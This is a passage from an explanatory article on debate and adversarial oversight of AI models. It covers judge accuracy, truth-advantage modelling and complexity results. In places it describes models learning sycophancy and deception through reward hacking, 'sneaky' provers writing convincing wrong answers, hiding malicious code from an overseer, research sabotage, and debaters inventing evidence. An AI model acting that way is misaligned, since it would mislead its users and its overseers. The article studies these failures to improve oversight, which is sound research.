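# Debate and adversarial oversight between equally capable AI systems

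## Oversight by setting AI systems against each other

Adversarial oversight is a way of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Two systems compete, for instance by arguing for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge (a person or a less capable AI model) uses the contest to decide what is true or safe. In recent work the competing systems are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that know more or reason better than whoever gives the feedback.

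The problem arises from how developers train models. On an easy task, a person can demonstrate what to do, and the model learns to imitate it. On a harder task, the person cannot do the work but can still recognise a good result, and developers turn such judgments into rewards, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that neither method can handle, where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Checking an answer can also be too expensive. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts, which a human reader could check passage by passage, but at an unreasonable expense for a single training label.

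A supervisor who misses errors also does damage during training. The model gets its reward for whatever the supervisor accepts, so training strengthens the very faults that the supervisor overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that models pick up this way. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which an AI model gives the feedback.)

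### How an opponent helps

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, or one attacks the other's answer. Under the original rules, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, including ones the judge would not have spotted. The debate also follows a single line of dispute down to a point small enough for the judge to check, so nobody has to go through every relevant consideration. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement for general readers, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

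Prover-verifier games use the opponent differently. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) described a game between a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited, trusted verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), one model writes solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles, a "helpful" one that aims at correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that aims at wrong solutions that look correct. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell them apart. The two roles never reply to each other. The sneaky role lets the verifier train on the kind of wrong solution most likely to fool it.

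Unlike debate, red-team against blue-team evaluations involve no argument. A red team tries to get something harmful past a set of safeguards, and a blue team tries to detect or prevent it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) includes a game in which one model hides a malicious function in a computer program and another inspects the code. The overseer is one of the two contestants, so the game tests how well oversight works against a competent opponent.

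### What the verdict is for

Developers can use the judge's verdict as a training reward. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a model solves a mathematics problem, a critic (a model trained to find faults in another's answer) argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge votes eight times. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If the solver wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas the second only withholds a reward. After training, developers can drop the debate and have the model answer directly.

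People can also use a verdict directly, by asking a question, hearing both sides and acting on the answer that seems right. A long record of verdicts could also support a claim about safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a claim for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument is that the system has become good at debate, that debating well implies mostly honest answers, that it stays honest throughout deployment, and that the setting tolerates the remaining errors. The argument depends on judges who reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make it strongly.

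For each of these purposes, the main measure is judge accuracy, the share of contests in which the verdict is correct. The baseline is chance, the accuracy of a judge who learns nothing from the contest, which is 50% when there are two equally likely answers.

### Consultancy, the usual baseline

Experimenters mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using both people and an AI model as experts. Their consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend, and the judge could ask questions before deciding. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound truthful to people who cannot tell whether it is telling the truth. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use, where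 the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept its answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

People are bad at judging when to trust an AI assistant if they never learn how their earlier decisions turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discuss five of them with an AI assistant, and then revise their answers. Participants who got feedback after each conversation came to follow an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which were not reliably different. Someone overseeing work beyond human ability is in the same position as the participants without feedback. In *Humans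 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after a consultancy, and their accuracy was 51% before and 49% after.

Still, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time and a real assistant might well be right more often. They therefore also measured how well the judge did with no help, which is often harder for debate to beat. Another remedy is "open" consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

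### Equal opponents in the original design

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They presented this as an empirical matter, which might hold in one setting and fail in another. They hoped that if it holds, two debaters who have each found their best strategy against the other will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A game for human players illustrates the claim. Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it is a cat, and Bob has to maintain that it is a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit to an eye there, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. This continues until they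 disagree about one particular pixel. Alice may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate, so she reveals that one and wins. Bob is as good a debater as Alice, but he has to make each new invention fit the rest of the picture, while her true statements already fit it. When people at OpenAI played the game informally, the honest side tended to win, and OpenAI says they usually slowed the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance.

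The claim would be of little use if Bob were far cleverer than Alice. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Their 2018 design secures this equality, called parity, by having copies of one model argue both sides. The order of speaking can still favour one side, so Irving and colleagues suggest letting both speak at once, holding the debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side some extra points, as the second player gets in Go.

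Debate needs opponents of equal ability, which invites an objection. If copies of one model argue both sides, each can match the other in choosing evidence, phrasing things well and exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The judge, who could not settle the question alone, now has two cases that look equally good. Stronger debaters would not help, because they would improve both cases. On this view, judge accuracy falls towards chance as the opponents become more evenly matched, and people mistake a random verdict for a finding. This is certainly true in some situations. Irving and colleagues remark that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Bob's story about the grass would also be as good as Alice's if the judge did not know what grass looks like and never saw a pixel.

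Chen and colleagues raise a related doubt. Debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful, and they think this may be unrealistic. They worry more about the assumption of truthfulness than the assumption of equality. Jones and colleagues provide some recent data on whether true claims are more persuasive in themselves. Advisers who argued for true claims did better than those who argued for false ones only when participants were already confident in their first answer. This result is discouraging for debate but not decisive, because the 2018 premise is about refutation, and each participant heard only one adviser, with nobody to refute a false claim.

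### What "equally capable" can mean

Equally capable debaters are often the same model. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues in 2026 trained one set of weights to play both solver and critic. Using the same model is the easiest way to match capability, but it does not guarantee an even contest when the two sides have different jobs. In preliminary runs of the 2026 experiments, which had no limit on critique length, the critic's critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques.

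It can also mean the same measured skill. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) has two debaters argue both sides of every question and averages the results, so that a win rate above 0.5 marks the more persuasive one. With many contestants, researchers fit Elo ratings, the skill scores that chess players use. If A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the probability that A wins is

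$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Equal Elo ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. Engels and colleagues fit two ratings to every model, one for evading oversight and one for providing it. These ratings can differ, so identical models can also be mismatched when one oversees the other. An even record between debaters does not show how often the judge was right, so judge accuracy has to be measured separately.

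Lastly, "equally capable" can mean having the same information and computing power. The "equally-capable" experts of Michael and colleagues had both read a story that the judge had not, though some were surely better debaters than others. Debate theory compares how much computation each side may use, and some of it tries to do without parity. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires an honest debater with limited running time to beat an opponent with no limit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) stays closer to parity, proving that one debater can gain an advantage over a dishonest one while using only slightly more computation.

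### The gap between the opponents and the gap to the judge

None of these meanings involves the judge, who is meant to be weaker than the debaters. The skill gap is the difference in persuasive ability between the two opponents, and it is separate from the gap between them and the judge. Experimenters can set the first to zero and make the second as wide as they like. Carro and colleagues did this by putting Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and using judges that ranged from people with no expertise in the subject, through small open models, to GPT-5.2, which was much nearer to the debaters in ability.

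Debaters may have an advantage over the judge in ability or only in information. Irving and colleagues had no superhuman debaters in 2018, so they gave the debaters an information advantage instead by hiding part of the evidence from the judge, as in the cat game. Many later experiments did the same by hiding a text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning and other skills, and that experiments should reflect this.

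Engels and colleagues report that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when 400 Elo points in general ability separate the judge from the debaters. That is close to the coin flip that the objection predicts, but the result doesn't show what happens when one debater is more capable than the other. Elasky and colleagues paired five stronger models with five weaker judges and found that debate improved the verdicts in three of the pairings. In all five, the same model wrote the answer and criticised it. The three pairings where debate helped were those in which the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

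## Why equal skill need not make the verdict a coin flip

Two equally skilled debaters will each win half their debates if they defend the correct answer equally often, but their equal skill does not determine how often the judge is right. Suppose A and B debate 200 questions, each defending the correct answer in 100 of them, and the correct answer wins three debates out of four, whoever defends it. A then wins 75 debates with the correct answer and 25 with the wrong one, for a total of 100, and B has the same record. The judge has picked the correct answer 150 times out of 200, an accuracy of 75%.

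The truth advantage in a debate is the degree to which verdicts lean towards the correct side when both opponents are equally skilled. It resembles the advantage of moving first in chess. White scores about 55% of the points, yet two equally strong players who alternate colours finish level on average, because the advantage comes from playing White and not from either player's skill.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, so a difference in skill could not explain the verdicts. With their most persuasive debaters, an LLM judge was right 76% of the time.

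Accuracy can also be high when the truth has no advantage at all. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who lets an AI system choose an answer and always believes it. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate. A lie would have worked just as well, though. They therefore propose measuring how much better an agent scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

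$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here ASD stands for agent score difference, $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the corresponding probability for the false answer. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero. If identical debaters argue both sides at the same time, the two probabilities come from one transcript and add up to 1, so the ASD is the log of the odds that the judge gives the true answer.

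### A model with two terms

Economists have made a similar separation for lawsuits. In the model in Hirshleifer and Osborne's *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), a party's success depends on how much the defendant was really at fault and on how much effort each side puts in. How closely the outcome tracks fault depends on how decisive effort is compared with fault. The essayist Scott Alexander similarly called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for the side that is right. According to LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, he limited this claim to ideal conditions that might never occur in real life.

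The model below is original here, apart from the Elo formula, which is standard. Call the debater who defends the correct answer the honest side, whatever that debater believes. Let $d$ be the honest side's lead in skill, which is negative if the honest side is the weaker debater, and let $t$ be the truth advantage. Then

$$P(\text{correct verdict}) = s(t + d), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

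Both quantities are log-odds, the natural logarithms of odds. A 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of ln 3, about 1.10. The logistic function $s$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Adding log-odds multiplies odds, so a truth advantage of 3 to 1 and a skill lead of 9 to 1 together give the honest side odds of 27 to 1.

The Elo formula is the same function on another scale. For a rating lead of $D$ points,

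$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}} = s\!\left(\frac{D \ln 10}{400}\right)$$

so one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A truth advantage of ln 3 is worth 191 points. Sports statisticians do the same sort of thing for home advantage. One rating system for national football teams adds 100 points to the home side, which gives it an expected score of 64% against an equal opponent.

Khan and colleagues measured something very close to $t$. They treated each debater as two players, with a "correct" rating $E^C$ for debates in which it had the right answer and an "incorrect" rating $E^I$ for the others. If debater 1 has the right answer against debater 2, the lead that decides the debate is $E_1^C - E_2^I$. Write $M$ for the midpoint of a debater's two ratings and $T$ for the difference between them, and the lead becomes

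$$E_1^C - E_2^I = (M_1 - M_2) + \frac{T_1 + T_2}{2}$$

The first term is $d$ and the second is $t$, both in Elo points. Between copies of one model, $d$ is zero, so only $t$ remains.

### What happens when the skill gap closes

When the debaters are equally skilled, $d$ is zero and the judge's accuracy is $s(t)$, which is 75% if $t$ = ln 3. Now suppose that one debater is better than the other by odds of 9 to 1, or 382 Elo points, and that a coin toss decides who argues for the correct answer. When the better debater does, the honest side has odds of 27 to 1 and the judge is right 96.4% of the time. When the weaker debater does, the odds are 3 to 9 and the judge is right 25% of the time. The average accuracy is 60.7%, well below the 75% for equally skilled debaters.

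| Skill gap (odds) | Skill gap (Elo points) | Accuracy, honest side stronger | Accuracy, honest side weaker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 to 1 | 191 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 to 1 | 382 | 96.4% | 25% | 60.7% |
| 27 to 1 | 573 | 98.8% | 10% | 54.4% |

The average falls because an honest side that already wins most debates would gain little from being more skilled than its opponent but lose much from being less skilled. In this model, for any positive $t$, widening a randomly assigned skill gap pushes average accuracy down towards 50%. When the gap is very large, the better debater nearly always wins, but has only an even chance of being assigned the correct answer. Parity therefore gives the best average accuracy that random assignment allows.

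If the gap in skill had instead always favoured the honest side, closing it would lower accuracy from 96.4% to 75%. A developer would have to know which side was honest to keep it stronger deliberately, and would then have no need for a debate. A lasting lead for the honest side would have to arise some other way, for instance if models argue better for what they believe and their beliefs are usually right.

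A debater's win rate can differ widely from the judge's accuracy. In the 9-to-1 case, the better debater wins 96.4% of debates with the correct answer and 75% with the wrong one, an average of 85.7%, but the judge is right only 60.7% of the time. That average win rate is equivalent to odds of 6 to 1, so an Elo rating fitted to it would put the skill gap at 311 points instead of the model's 382. Ratings fitted to results averaged over both sides therefore somewhat understate the skill gap whenever the truth has an advantage.

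When the debaters are equally skilled, accuracy is 50% only if $t$ is zero. If $t$ is negative, the wrong answer is easier to defend and accuracy falls below 50%, to 25% when $t$ = −ln 3. In that case, a 9-to-1 skill gap with sides assigned at random would raise average accuracy to 39.3%, because such a gap pulls the average towards 50% from above or below. Someone who knew that $t$ was negative could reverse the verdicts, but they would need questions with known answers to find that out.

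### How the truth advantage could change as both sides improve

If better debaters improve both cases equally, as the objection to debate between equals assumed, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. Let $h(c)$ be the strength of the best case that a debater of capability $c$ can make for the correct answer, and $w(c)$ the same for the wrong answer, both in log-odds. The truth advantage is the difference, $t(c) = h(c) - w(c)$. Equal gains leave $t(c)$ unchanged, so a judge who was right 75% of the time stays at 75%. Accuracy falls towards chance only if the wrong case improves faster than the correct one.

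$t$ could also grow with capability if skill mostly helps debaters find evidence, because a correct answer usually has more evidence behind it and fewer contradictions for an opponent to expose. Khan and colleagues saw this in 2024 on questions about stories that the judge had not read. They made 20 debaters out of four LLMs, strengthening some by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. They also read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations, which left the honest side plenty of room to improve.

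Later work on similar questions is consistent with this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. Near 75% accuracy, that gain corresponds to roughly 37 Elo points of truth advantage. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* reports a correlation of 0.89 between a debating strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on questions held back for testing. However, that run used only ten questions, and the strategies included a family of deliberately inept ones, which widens the range of ratings and makes a high correlation more likely.

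Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a similar trend on mathematics problems where only the debaters had a calculator. Agents that scored better overall also gained more from arguing for the truth. They call the experiment demonstrative, since it used only 100 questions and one judge model. The trend did not appear in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues found the opposite. When they selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, consultants gained more when defending wrong answers than when defending correct ones. The lack of an opponent cannot fully explain this, because Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did see the upward trend when the judge read a single argument with no reply. They suspect that the conversation between consultant and judge makes the judge easier to manipulate.

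The truth advantage might instead level off. Once both debaters reliably find the decisive argument, more skill adds little, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe (Engels and colleagues' example of skill that no longer helps). The judge can also limit the advantage, either because it can't follow better arguments or because it mostly relies on what it already knows. Kenton and colleagues found something like a plateau in 2024. They had five debaters of different strength make opening arguments, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage rose slightly with the debater's rating when the judge lacked the source text, but there was no clear trend when judge and debaters had the same material. The researchers suspected that judges without the text depend more on what the debaters tell them. Having Gemini 1.5 Pro write four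 arguments and submit the most persuasive one seemed to raise its rating, but judge accuracy did not change significantly. A plateau like this would hold accuracy at $s(t)$ rather than make the verdict random, and any further improvement would have to come from a better judge or different rules.

$t$ could shrink. If it fell from 191 Elo points to 50, accuracy at parity would fall from 75% to 57%. This would happen if, as debaters became more capable, they improved faster at building false arguments than at refuting them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a major obstacle of this kind in debate theory, where one debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute.

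False evidence would have a similar effect. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters could mark a quotation as verified only if its words appeared in the story. Without that check, they note, the debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Part of the advantage in these experiments may also come from the models being bad at lying. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both used models whose training had encouraged honesty, and both warn that this could affect their results. A model without that training might argue for wrong answers much better, which would shrink the truth advantage even with the same evidence on each side.

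$t(c)$ could also grow while debaters are still learning to choose good quotations, then shrink once they can construct arguments that nobody can check. Most of the debaters in the experiments that found growth were models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones, so those results cannot rule out a later decline.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for a judge's bias towards one position, such as preferring the first answer. Such a bias works much like a randomly assigned skill gap. If it multiplies the favoured side's odds by 3 and $t$ is ln 3, the judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer has the favoured position and 50% when it does not, or 70% on average. Kenton and colleagues found that LLM judges often had a positional bias, and that it was stronger in debate than in other protocols. Running every debate in both orders did not remove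 the bias, so they recommend just randomising the order. Randomising stops the bias from systematically favouring one side, but does not restore the lost accuracy.

In the model, $t$ is also the same for every question. If $t$ were instead ln 9 on half the questions and zero on the other half, its average would still be ln 3, but accuracy would be 90% on one half and 50% on the other, which averages 70% rather than 75%. Uneven difficulty also affects how much repeating a debate helps. If $t$ is ln 3 on every question, the majority verdict of three independent debates is right 84.4% of the time. If the judge is instead always right on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, accuracy is again 75%, but repetition does not improve it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* deals with difficulty in one of its training set-ups by giving each question its own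 Elo rating, as if the question were an opponent that the two debaters had to beat together.

Carro and colleagues argue that researchers cannot measure a debate's effect from the judge's accuracy afterward unless they also record what the judge believed beforehand. If a judge were right 75% of the time both before and after, the result would suggest a truth advantage of ln 3, or 191 Elo points, even though the debate had contributed nothing. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, the odds of a correct verdict would double from 1.5 to 3, and the debate would account for only 120 of the 191 points.

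Finally, a debater's skill can depend on which side it is defending. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already hold. It adapts Khan and colleagues' split ratings, dividing each model's debates by whether the assigned side matched the model's initial view. When copies of one model debate a question that the model would answer correctly, this bonus goes to the honest side and looks like part of the truth advantage. If the model would answer incorrectly, both copies share the mistake and the bonus goes to the dishonest side. So $t$ would be lowest, and possibly negative, on the questions where a supervisor most needs the debate to expose an error.

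## What theory promises when both sides can argue perfectly

In the model above, researchers have to measure the truth advantage. For some debates, theorists can derive it by assuming that both sides argue perfectly and working out who wins. Computer scientists have done this for debates in which the judge can check small steps, and economists have done it for rivals who control what a decision-maker learns. Both groups have found conditions under which two perfectly matched opponents lead the judge to the right answer every time.

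### A debate about counting primes

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a range too long for the judge to go through. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15, and the answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can tell whether a number is prime, but has time to test only one. Alice gives a total, and Bob tries to show it is wrong.

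Suppose Alice says seven. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. She splits that half in turn, and they continue until a single number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
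| 15 | 1 | 0 | |

Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so at least one half is always wrong, and Bob disputes a wrong half each time. Eventually Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have counted a different non-prime instead, but Bob would have traced the error to that number in the same way. If she had said six and counted truthfully throughout, Bob would have had no false half to dispute, and she would have won however clever he was.

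Narrowing 16 numbers down to one takes four halvings, and narrowing down about a million takes 20. So the judge's work grows very slowly, although the debaters may have to do a huge amount of counting.

### Why one side can always win

All possible debates on a question form a game tree. Each branch is a possible statement, and each branch tip is a finished debate with the judge's verdict. We can find out who wins under perfect play by working backwards from the tips. When it is Alice's turn, she is winning if at least one of her statements leads to a position that she wins. When it is Bob's turn, she is winning only if all of his statements do. Repeating this back to the start shows that one of the two debaters can force a win.

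This procedure makes no reference to truth, so the honest side wins only if the rules and the judge's final test let Alice force a win from the opening exactly when her answer is correct, as the halving rule does. Under such rules, two perfect debaters who can choose their own answers will both give the correct one, because any other answer loses.

A single debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might choose Bali if the debate stopped after Bob's first statement, or Alaska if it stopped after Alice's reply. The debate therefore has to continue until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.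 The rules assume that each debater has already chosen the strongest reply available, so Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

### Debate and PSPACE

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists usually treat such procedures as feasible. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time judge can solve alone, and NP contains those for which such a judge can check a proof that someone else supplies.

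An opponent takes the judge further. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure and $q$ the question. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

or in words, when there is a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and, as far as anyone knows, brings harder problems within reach. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include predicting the state of a deterministic simulation after exponentially many steps, and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

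Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. This judge is a procedure designed for the problem, so the theorem does not imply that a sensible person listening to an argument would do as well. They describe the theorem as an analogy.

The mathematics is much older than the proposal. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), described a computer that can branch in two ways. It accepts at an "existential" branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" branch only if all of them do. These are the rules for Alice's and Bob's turns in the game tree. They proved that the problems such machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), Chandra and Stockmeyer also showed that a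 referee can settle any PSPACE problem by watching two competing provers who see each other's messages.

The judge can decide more problems when each prover sees only its own exchanges with the judge. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) describes results that Feige and Kilian published in 1997 for this setting, with a judge who can ask random questions. With many rounds, the judge can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. With one question to each prover and one answer from each, the judge can again decide only the problems in PSPACE.

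As Gutoski also recounts, a single untrusted prover with no opponent can convince a judge of any true claim in PSPACE if the judge asks suitable random questions. In debate, Bob replaces those questions by finding the weak point, so the judge needs neither randomness nor skill at interrogation.

### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read a very long transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of it the judge can skip. The paper considers a yes-or-no function $f$ of an $n$-bit input. Two debaters who both see the input take turns writing bits, one arguing that the value of $f$ is 0 and the other that it is 1. The judge then reads some bits of the input or the transcript, choosing each based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of $f$ is the smallest number of bits the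 judge can read, however long the transcript is, and still always be right, provided that the honest debater plays well.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of $m$ simple logic gates computes $f$. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or points out that her final value is 1. If the answer is 0 and Alice has computed every gate correctly, Bob can do neither. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, that makes 23 bits.

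The same method works on any polynomial-time judge, because the judge's procedure can be written as a circuit. After the debate, Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, gate by gate, and Bob names a faulty gate if there is one. A new judge checks only that gate. The circuit has at most about $n^k$ gates for some fixed $k$, so the new judge reads about $k \log_2 n + 3$ bits. For every problem in PSPACE, the judge therefore needs to read only O(log *n*) bits, or at most a constant times $\log n$.

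The converse also holds if PSPACE is extended to PSPACE/poly, which adds a fixed set of notes, of polynomial length, for each input length. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads at most $a \log_2 n$ bits can reach fewer than $n^a$ different positions. The debaters can leave out rounds that the judge never reads, and the judge's whole procedure fits into a table of polynomial size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the functions decidable by a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

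They say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem. That figure leaves out the constant factor. Twenty is close to the minimum for any function that depends on all million bits, because the verdict of a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can depend on at most $2^\ell$ positions in the input. If the old judge's circuit has $n^2$ gates, cross-examination takes 43 bits, and if it has $n^3$, it takes 63. These are still very few bits for a person to read.

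Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) had already found something similar in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. If the debaters use the right format, a judge who tosses O(log *n*) coins to choose which bits of the debate to read needs only a constant number of them to decide all the problems in PSPACE and no others. This judge has a small chance of error, and the count leaves out the bits of the input. The 2026 measure includes them and allows no error. Letting the judge toss coins would hardly lower that measure, since a judge who is right two-thirds of the time still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits when every input bit matters.

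### Why the rules matter as much as the debaters

Perfect debaters can also leave the judge at exactly 50%. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates in which each side can only reveal facts one at a time and cannot lie about them. If each side has $N$ turns and the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, the honest side can reveal all of them, and the judge gets the right answer. If the answer depends on $N+1$ facts, the debate can fail completely.

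Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 16 switches are on, and each switch was set by a coin toss. Each debater has 15 turns. The honest one uses them to reveal 15 switches, while the other spends every turn on irrelevant facts. The answer still depends on the last switch, so the judge can only guess, just as at the start. More skill would not help the honest debater, which has already played as well as it can.

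The halving rule solves this problem easily. Alice says whether the total is odd, then does the same for each group of eight, and Bob disputes her claim about one group. After four halvings, the judge looks at one switch. Alice's claims now cover many switches at once, and she has to stand by them. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such commitments are critical to debate's success.

A small 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues tested how much it helps the judge if the dishonest player must commit to an answer in advance. Two players using the same search program saw a handwritten digit and together revealed six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. In the debates, it was right 88.9% of the time when the dishonest player had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when that player could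 let it settle on any wrong digit. The players were close to perfect in both cases, so the commitment rule accounts for most of the difference.

Debates that weigh pros and cons have another weakness. Kovařík and Carey show that if the pieces of evidence are independent, each perfect debater presents its strongest ones, and the result depends on how many each has time for. Suppose the correct answer has ten arguments in its favour, each of which doubles its odds, while the wrong answer has two, each of which multiplies its odds by four. All the evidence together favours the correct answer by $2^{10}$ to $4^2$, or 64 to 1. But if each side may make only two arguments, the odds are 4 to 16, and the judge thinks the correct answer is 20% likely. With up to four arguments each, the judge thinks the two answers are equally likely, and with five the correct answer is ahead. The judge in this model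 does not take into account that both sides have picked their best evidence.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that does not require knowing the answer. In their debates, if whoever speaks last has a large advantage, the outcome is not close to the truth for at least some questions of that kind. Developers could therefore swap the order of speakers and see how much the verdict changes.

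### Rivals who control the evidence

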